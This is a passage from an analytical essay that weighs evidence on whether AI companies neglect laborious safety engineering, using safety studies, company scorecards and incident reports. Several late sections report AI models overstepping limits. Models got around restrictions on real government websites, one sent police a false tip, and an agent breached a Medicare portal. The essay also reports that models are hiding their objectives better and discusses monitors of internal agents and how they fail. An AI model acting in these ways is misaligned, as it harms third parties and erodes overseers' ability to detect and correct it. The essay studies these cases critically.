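The most consistent finding is that antitakeover laws, weaker shareholder suits, earnings targets, empowered lenders and Chinese imports all did less harm where unions were strong. Analysts also made less difference there, because there was less for them to correct. Union members see the machines every day, and they are the ones who get hurt. Caskey and Ozel found that earnings targets also did less harm where insurance for injured workers was expensive, and at firms that relied on government contracts, since governments often turn away bidders with poor safety records. Both conditions make safety more profitable for the firm, so a manager chasing profit has less reason to cut it.

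These findings and the explanation for them deserve some caution. The explanation came after the results, and an idea as flexible as "able to see safety" is easy to stretch to fit them. Caskey and Ozel, Bradley and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and Mao all used the same OSHA survey, so their findings are less independent than those of four studies would normally be. The unionised industries also differ from others in age, size and type of work. The explanation would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which watchers would help, then tested the prediction on new records.

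### Why AI companies may behave differently

The injuries in these studies happen to workers whom the company insures and may have to replace. The worst harms from a frontier model would mostly fall on people with no connection to its developer. Pressure for long-term profit seems to have improved safety at nuclear reactors and factories owned by private equity, but it would do less to prevent such harms. It should work better for securing model weights, because their theft would also harm the developer.

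A similar study of AI would also have almost nothing to measure, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and no catastrophe on record. By contrast, the average workplace in Bradley and colleagues' sample had nearly eight recordable injuries per 100 employees a year, so a 10% difference shows up clearly across thousands of workplaces. Nuclear researchers had several decades of shutdowns at about a hundred reactors and still could not agree on the effect of a sale. Minor incidents could stand in for major ones, as they did for Hausman, but nobody has shown that minor misbehavior by a model predicts serious misbehavior in the way that small reactor faults presumably predict large ones.

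In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 2026) graded the previous year's performance of all 95 reactors it oversees and put 90 of them in the highest category, after thousands of hours of inspection per reactor. The grades can be compared because every plant reports the same events by the same definitions. No inspector keeps a comparable record for frontier AI developers. The developers have no common definition of a security breach or an unread alert, and the incidents that become public are mostly those that companies disclose or journalists uncover.

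Staff are best placed to notice neglected safety work at an AI company, as union members are in a factory. *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, by Bozos and others, studied state laws that protect critics from lawsuits intended to silence them. Injury rates fell at workplaces in states that adopted these laws, relative to the same companies' workplaces elsewhere, and fell more where the laws were stronger. Stronger protection for speaking out might help at AI companies too, but an engineer who tells the public that nobody reads the access logs also tells anyone who hopes to steal the model.

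## Scorecards of what AI companies publish and do

No regulator inspects frontier developers as thoroughly as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors, so outsiders comparing the companies rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. They list things a responsible developer would do, search each company's website, model reports and research papers for signs of them, and give it a score. Some lists include both public gestures and laborious work, so readers can roughly compare the two within the same company.

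### Thirty questions about a promise

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights and publish reports on what their models can do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

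*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions about whether the company keeps weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes, so leaks and press reports did not count.

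Two of the researchers independently answered all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). Two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores involve a good deal of judgement. The team settled the other 117 by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the companies' promise to "protect children". Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

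OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with 4. The average was about 52 per cent. (Different versions of the paper give figures between 52 and 54, but the individual scores in the full version average 52.3.) This average overstates how well the companies did, because four of the questions concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-made pictures and sound, and companies that make neither pictures nor sound usually got the points anyway. Without those questions, the average drops to 46 per cent.

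The table shows who earned the point for some of the other questions.

| What the company had to show | Companies out of 16 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 | All |
| It has joined a forum for sharing safety information | 16 | All |
| It reports uses for which the model is unsuitable | 15 | All but Apple |
| It keeps model weights in a secure environment | 4 | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
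| It limits access to weights | 3 | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| It tests for every risk the commitments list | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| It shares unpublished information with the government | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| It gives its trust and safety team enough resources or authority | 2 | Google, Inflection |
| It runs an insider-threat programme | 1 | Anthropic |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 | None |

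A company can earn any of the three most common points with a document or a membership. All 16 got the forum point for belonging to the same government-run consortium, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score for reporting capabilities to market forces, since a list of what a model can do also advertises it. Most of the rarer points require staff, time or a willingness to let somebody object. Google and Inflection, for instance, earned theirs by including trust and safety checks in the pre-launch process and authorising the team to block malicious users.

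The last row, on helping the public understand AI, does not fit. This work is visible, popular and fairly easy, so managers who enjoy esteem should have done it readily. Perhaps the scorers applied a strict standard, since several companies offer courses on AI and earned a separate point for education. Either way, visibility alone does not predict which points the companies earned.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 39 per cent. Membership earned a point because the forum shares information about risks, but that added only about 3 percentage points. The members include the leading developers, which had the most to report, and the White House had written the commitments largely for those developers. The gap is therefore weak evidence that joining an association makes a company more careful.

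### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies by expert judgement instead of a tally of points. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, asked seven researchers and governance experts to do the grading. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. The reviewers graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an F as 0 and an A+ as 4.3.

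| Company | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B− | C | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | C− | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | C− | F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D− | D− | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D− | F | F | 0.33 |

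The top three companies did far better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Their grades average 2.9 for the former and 1.2 for the latter. (The institute's summary mentions a ceiling of C− for existential safety, but no company in its grade table has more than a D+.)

Information sharing is a fair measure of visible safety commitments. Five of its ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own questionnaire, and on another for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute promotes.

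The existential safety grade is a poorer measure of rigorous safety engineering. Two of its four indicators cover research and support for outside researchers, which are also visible. A low grade may also reflect a hard problem more than neglected work, since nobody has yet worked out how to control a system much more capable than its makers.

The reviewers' comments on the other areas make better comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies for staff who want to report concerns, and the reviewers gave credit for anonymous channels and some protection against retaliation. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating reports and for checking that the system works. A policy and a hotline are easy to set up, but investigating a complaint against a senior colleague involves the kind of conflict that managers who want a quiet life avoid.

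Testing follows a similar pattern. The top three companies all had documented tests for dangerous abilities, but none of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so they must recruit and supervise volunteers rather than just query a model. Almost no company had an independent expert review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its model had been in broad use inside the company for a period. No other company explained how its external tests related to internal use, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was slower than its rivals or only more candid.

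Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks, documents that set out which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Few of the thresholds are numerical, and it is often unclear who could enforce them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI's framework names no decision-maker. Writing a clear rule would take an afternoon, so laziness about paperwork can't explain the gaps. The difficulty for managers would come later, in the argument they would face when the rule required them to stop.

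The same reasoning may explain why Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. But fear of falling behind explains the change at least as well, since some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

Companies can get credit for signing safety commitments even when they do little afterwards. Four companies in the index have no safety framework, and the ones among them that had signed international safety commitments got slightly better grades for it. One reviewer called the commitments generic. The institute's press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reported that the chief executive of Z.ai had just signed a call to ban superintelligence until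 it is controllable. Seven months later, Z.ai got an F for existential safety. The reviewers thought it left the problem entirely to government guidance.

The institute hopes that publishing the grades will push companies to do better by putting their reputations at stake. In the illustrative model, the grades raise the return to visibility (*r*) and leave the private return to engineering (*b*) almost unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of rewards for measurable work implies that a company that wants a better grade will put its effort into work the graders can see.

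### What silence hides

Model-weight security was the lowest-scoring of the eight areas in the White House study. The average was 17 per cent, eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none scored above 67 per cent (two points out of three). One passage in the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings gives the average as 22.9 per cent, which can't be right, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most 67 per cent cannot average more than 21 per cent.

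Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a sensible company keeps quiet about its security, and they point out that most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A zero means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a company with excellent hidden security would get the same score as one with none.

Scorers found one insider-threat programme among the 16 companies. They would find one if a single company had a programme and disclosed it. They would also expect to find one if ten companies had programmes and each had a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it in public. Both cases are hypothetical, but the count fits either.

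Some of the eleven companies also had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues note that some of the signatories largely do not develop models, and Meta gives away the weights of its leading models. A more generous comparison uses only the five companies that scored above zero for weight security (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Even these companies showed much less of their security than of their reporting, averaging 53 per cent for weight security and 83 per cent for public reporting. That gap of about 30 points compares with 48 points for all 16 companies.

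Secrecy does not fully explain that remaining gap. A company that says it has an insider-threat programme tells a thief very little, and at least one company satisfied each of the three questions about weights. But customers rarely choose a chatbot for its access controls, so a careful company might not bother to mention them.

Bug bounties are a better test, because a company can't run one in secret. They pay outsiders who find and report flaws, so outsiders have to know about them. The commitments asked companies to offer bounties or prizes for finding weaknesses in their AI systems and to include those systems in existing schemes. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 34 per cent. The prizes cost a large company almost nothing, but somebody has to read the reports, reply to the people who sent them and fix the flaws. The low scores are the study's best evidence that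 companies neglect laborious work and do not merely hide it. Bounties may matter less to companies that build few models, though, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored either 50 or 100 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of its scorecard because, it says, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights. It assessed how they test their models for hacking abilities instead. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, score nondisclosure as a zero, and neither scorecard measures how hard the weights are to steal.

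The institute also admits that it often can't tell a company that is bad at disclosure from one that is bad at safety. Its own grades give some sign that the two can differ. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D for information sharing but a C− for current harms, an area based largely on how models perform in safety tests and on the harm they have reportedly done. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got better grades for information sharing than for current harms. A C− is only modest praise, since one reviewer considered the safety tests a check of basic functionality.

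Public documents can also make a company look more careful than it is. OpenAI earned two of the three points for weight security by describing a secure research environment and access controls. Staff complaints about its shared code repository suggest that daily practice was looser, though OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights. It may have deserved both points, but nobody could tell from its published documents alone.

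### Openness can shrink

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on their openness, using 100 questions on topics such as training data, risk tests and effects on society. According to the abstract of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ten developers averaged 37 points in the first edition. Six months later, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of only searching for information themselves, and the average on the same questions rose to 58. Much of this disclosure must have taken little effort, or companies could not have produced it so quickly.

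The average then fell to 40 points across 13 companies in the latest edition, from December 2025, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a post by the index's researchers for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers made several questions stricter and added four companies with low scores, xAI (14), Midjourney (14), Alibaba (26) and DeepSeek (32). Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

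But some companies became more secretive. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored much higher.

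The fall doesn't fit well with the view that rich companies treat visible commitments as an amenity. Alchian and Kessel expected companies to cut amenities when money gets tight, but Google and Meta were among seven companies that made up over a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Stronger competition could explain the fall, because it reduces visible spending in the illustrative model. Another possible explanation is that customers and politicians stopped rewarding openness. Publishing details of training data may also help rivals and provide evidence for copyright lawsuits, which makes it riskier than signing a pledge.

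The Future of Life Institute's grades also fell between December 2025 and July 2026. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade and only Meta got a higher one. Here too the indicators had changed, and the ones the institute added, on serious incidents and military use, were likely to lower grades.

Some scorers have ties to the industry. Kevin Klyman worked on both the White House study and the transparency index, then took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the scores were final before he joined Google and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Few people know enough to grade these companies well, and the companies want to hire them.

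### Companies with old fortunes and companies without

Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft earned large profits from search, advertising, phones and software long before the current AI boom, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business. If rents pay for safety, the four older companies should do more of it. If managers use rents to avoid effort, these companies should do less of the laborious work, and if managers use rents to win esteem, they should do more for good causes. The table compares the two groups' average scores in the White House study, with and without Apple, whose score is far below the others'.

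| Commitment | Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft | The same without Apple | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 42% | 56% | 100% |
| Sharing information | 63% | 75% | 100% |
| Securing model weights | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| Bug bounties | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Labelling AI-made content | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 61% | 76% | 86% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 83% | 63% |
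| Help with society's great challenges | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| All 30 questions | 58% | 72% | 82% |

The newer companies did better overall, with their largest leads in testing, model weight security and bug bounties. The older ones led only in research on risks to society, which includes privacy and protecting children, and in helping with great challenges such as climate change, cancer and education. Alchian and Kessel predicted that monopolists would give more to education, science and charity, and these two commitments are the study's closest equivalent to such gifts. We would expect this pattern if companies with rents indulge in good causes and neglect tedious work.

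We would also expect this result for several other reasons. The scores are based on few points. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned two of the six possible points for great challenges, and one more would have raised their scores from 33 to 50 per cent. Large companies have long had education programmes and research departments that a young company hasn't had time to build. Meta's zero for weight security partly reflects its decision to give weights away. Apple signed the commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

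The companies also sell different things, so a dangerous model would do far more damage to Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, than to Microsoft. The newer companies therefore have a higher private return to safety, whatever their managers are like. Their founders also made safety a stated purpose and recruited people who cared about it, so the managers' concern for real safety (*m* in the model) may be higher too.

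The two groups also do not differ neatly in how sheltered they are from competition or shareholders. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so some of Microsoft's rents paid for OpenAI's work. Google earns rents in search but competes as hard as any company in AI. Meta's founder controls most of its votes and so has little to fear from shareholders, but Microsoft's chief executive lacks that protection.

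Choosing OpenAI and Anthropic to represent new companies is a problem because they are the most successful newcomers. The AI Safety Index covers more of them. The average overall score is 1.40 for Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which have rich parent companies, and 1.21 for the six others, so the companies with older fortunes now score higher. But xAI is hard to classify, since it is young and backed by one of the world's richest people. If we count it among the companies with old fortunes, their average drops to 1.21 and the newcomers' average rises to 1.32. Because the ranking depends on how we classify one company, it can't support a general claim about rents.

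How open a company is may depend more on what it sells, and to whom, than on its age or wealth. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest, and scored about five times as many points on questions about how they build their models. IBM, which is more than a century old, got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. The index's researchers concluded that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry. Four companies are too few to refute that, but customers may also matter, since a bank that buys an AI model is more likely than a teenager using a chatbot to ask what went into it.

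## Insider accounts, audits and incident reports from AI companies

Former employees, outside reviewers and incident reports sometimes reveal what companies leave out of the documents that scorecards grade. Each case concerns one company at one time, so it can show that something happens but not how often. Most cases also have several possible explanations, such as managers avoiding effort, indulging a cause, pursuing profit or hurrying to stay ahead of rivals.

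### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all of humanity combined. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

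Sources said OpenAI's Superalignment team had to rely on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

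The promise was so vague that a breach is hard to prove. Nobody told the team whether to expect, for example, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth. Even if the allocation had been spread evenly, the team would have received only about a fifth of it by May 2024, ten months into the 48-month promise. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI did not mean to keep its promise, though a company that planned to deliver most of the allocation in the fourth year might have refused them too.

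The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, so OpenAI owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 250 units a year by the fourth year, 5 units would be 2 per cent of that year's use. So a small share of current computing power would not by itself break the promise.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes. They wanted to concentrate on testing the models OpenAI was building, and less on theoretical ways of making much later models safe. OpenAI moved the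 rest of the team, which had numbered about 25, to other jobs in the company.

Laziness explains little of this, since approving a request for chips takes an executive a few minutes and the researchers were asking to do more work. The theory that managers indulge safety work as an amenity explains more. OpenAI got credit for the pledge on the day it was announced, but keeping it later meant giving Superalignment chips that could otherwise have trained or run products. Amenities are vulnerable when resources run short, and OpenAI was short of chips.

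Altman and Brockman's reply sounds more like a business decision. Testing a model that is about to go on sale prevents embarrassing and expensive faults, so it has a higher private return than research on systems that do not exist yet. But haste would have led to the same choice, and nothing in the accounts distinguishes haste from business judgment.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then took him back. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Sutskever had voted for the firing, and nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its chips. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a manager gaining shelter, because Altman had less to fear from the board after the crisis. But the team lost its patron in the same week, and the staff and investors who had brought Altman back wanted the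 company to grow.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause, that he had not known about it and was embarrassed by it, and that he would fix it. Agreements of this kind keep most people quiet, so the accounts that reach outsiders come from those who feel strongly enough to take the risk.

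In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

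If Korbak is right, OpenAI's managers resemble the sheltered managers Alchian and Kessel describe, who prefer colleagues that never say anything annoying. If OpenAI is right, it was enforcing the kind of information control that an insider-threat programme requires. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the company would have to keep the details private either way.

### Pledges to pause become conditional

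A promise to stop work is potentially the most expensive safety commitment a developer can make. Anthropic made one in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

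The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company has changed since September 2023, and the table shows some of the changes that relaxed a requirement.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent rounds left teams too little time to improve the tests |
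| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The few employees able to steal a model add little to the risks that the standard addresses |
| February 2026 | No more unconditional promise to pause | If one company pauses, the least careful ones set the pace |
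| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance | Some details are too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share widely |

Wang and colleagues found that, by the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only one of 16 companies that had shown it ran an insider-threat programme. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its standard did not have to withstand a skilled insider. It reasoned that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions than to steal it. The other danger it considered was an AI system sabotaging research from inside the company, which doesn't require theft either.

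This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic may have kept the programme running at full strength. But the exemption applied to the part of security that is hardest on colleagues, where the quiet-life hypothesis would predict one. The policy covers insiders again at a higher level of capability. For models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers, it recommends controls that even the chief executive could not bypass.

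The end of the unconditional pause in February 2026 drew much more attention. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that stopped alone would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executive of Google DeepMind had recently said similarly that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

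Anthropic had always called its Responsible Scaling Policy a living document. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that in several years of conversations, Anthropic's employees never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, only as something Anthropic might revise as it learned more. Staff who believed this had more reason to join and stay than the later policy would have given them.

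Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pledges. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Several of the reviewers are known for their worries about AI and so are likely to judge such changes severely, but the changes themselves are documented.

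A company gives up little by promising to stop at a threshold that is years away. As its models get closer to the threshold, it stands to lose more by keeping the promise. Managers who made the promise for the esteem will then want to be released from it, as will those who care only about profit and those who fear a rival. The weakened pledges therefore rule out only managers so attached to the idea of pausing that they would do it no matter what the company lost.

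Anthropic did take on some new work in return. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, and it publicly grades its own progress on those goals. According to the policy, the roadmap should help with work that is hard to prioritise because it needs sacrifices from several departments and can conflict with commercial goals. Anthropic is admitting in writing that its own staff find safety engineering a burden. Its managers are trying to use a public commitment to force themselves to do the less visible work, which might succeed if the grades are honest.

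### What a reviewer saw behind a risk report

METR had the chance to compare Anthropic's public account with its private practice when it reviewed part of the company's risk report. In that report, Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. METR's best guess, given in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic was right.

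METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

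A company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe poses little risk, whether its managers are diligent or lazy. Anthropic's policy allows an early case for safety to rest heavily on what the models cannot do. But such a case gets weaker with every new model, unless someone has meanwhile done the laborious work needed to support a different argument.

We would expect this gap between the public and private evidence if managers put more effort into the document than into the monitoring. But companies may also withhold examples that would help an attacker, and nobody yet knows how to monitor such systems very well. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents working inside the company, which OpenAI has since extended.

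Managers who wanted to avoid trouble would not have shown METR the examples. Anthropic has since gone further and given METR staff access like that of its own employees. Inviting a critic in takes some courage, though it also brings credit. Anthropic's policy strictly requires an outside review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of Anthropic's board, asks for one, and the second is when a report leaves out important information about models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

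### Incidents that took months to come to light

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in a murder investigation, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The police system marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

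Anthropic described other episodes of the same kind in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, its models acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, they got around a restriction when they should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

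Catching such a tip sooner means reading the logs, and their volume is an obstacle. Suppose a company keeps a million transcripts of its models' sessions and a person needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 people working for a year. If an AI monitor reads them first and flags one in a thousand, people have only 1,000 to check, which takes about 83 hours.

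With a good monitor, a company can check its logs with two weeks of one person's work. Late detection would mean that the monitor was poor, that nobody had set it to look for this sort of action, or that nobody followed up, and only the last is plain shirking. The company also had very little to gain from catching the tip sooner, since the tip did no damage beyond some bad publicity, and a manager who thought only of profit might reasonably have put the staff on something else.

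In a more serious case, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A delay like this can come from slow detection or slow disclosure. Detecting a breach takes diligence, but even if the security team had done its job perfectly, a manager who dislikes conflict could put off the unpleasant conversation with the government.

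Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. Counting such cases is a poor way to compare companies, because one that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. The published failures are mild evidence of diligence, since a manager who wanted to avoid effort would have left old transcripts unexamined.

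### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. Its list of risks is unusually long. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But investors may later sue a company over anything its prospectus leaves out, so a long list is weak evidence of how seriously managers take the dangers.

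Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already bypassed them. It warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could undermine the work meant to catch it. Models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic expects that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

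Anthropic promises in its policy that, once its models can automate AI research, it will collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. This would remove most of the tedium of running an insider-threat programme, so managers who want a quiet life would have much less reason to neglect it. But the company would be trusting one model to report on another, and a person would still have to check the monitor.

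EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safety decisions involve commercial goals and competitive pressure. The company also expects that a harmful event could bring lawsuits, damage its reputation and drive customers away, and it doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe. In the earlier illustrative model, these expected losses make the private return to engineering (*b*) positive for ordinary accidents, but they raise it much less for a disaster so large that the company would not survive to pay for it.

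Statements about what a company has already done are more informative than its warnings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new base model while it strengthened its protection against the theft of model weights. This is the best evidence in any of these cases against the claim that AI managers shirk rigorous safety engineering, because a large team had to wait for protections that outsiders can hardly see.

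If a new model raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, each month of such a wait would cost the company roughly $270 million in sales. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. The tenth is invented, and the true figure could be much higher for a company whose revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

The month-long delay is harder to read as a sacrifice, because protecting the weights is the safety work most likely to pay for itself. A manager who cared only about long-term profit might also have waited. The delay is clearer evidence against haste, since the company stopped in the middle of a race. Investors know of only this one delay, not how many others the security team asked for and didn't get.

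In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow down only if the whole industry did. On this reading, the filing's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. But a company has a reason to understate its sacrifices for safety when it is asking investors for money, just as it has a reason to overstate them when it is recruiting researchers worried about safety.

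### Managers who fear what they are building

Some people at these companies say they think their own work could end in catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and the prospectus acknowledges that concerns about existential risk exist "within our organization". A manager who believes this may prefer rigorous safety engineering to other causes, and could find reading access logs as satisfying as founding an institute. The manager's concern for real safety (*m* in the model) would then be large, and protection from rivals and shareholders should lead to more safety engineering.

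People have given up jobs to act on such beliefs. Sutskever and at least six other safety researchers besides Leike left OpenAI in the months before Kahn's article. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle powerful AI responsibly. Their departures are good evidence that they cared. But they also weaken the theory that conscientious managers will use a company's rents well, because each resignation leaves the company in the hands of people who were less worried or more willing to stay.

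Anthropic has also accepted a costly dispute with the US government. It refused to give the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War then labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases or go elsewhere.

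Managers who wanted a quiet life would have signed the contract, so the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders were not seeking one. It is also fairly strong evidence against simple profit-seeking, although a reputation for principle helps with recruiting and with some customers. But the whole dispute took place in public. It shows what Anthropic's leaders will do for a cause when they are being watched, and is a poor guide to how well the company follows up on routine alerts that outsiders never see.

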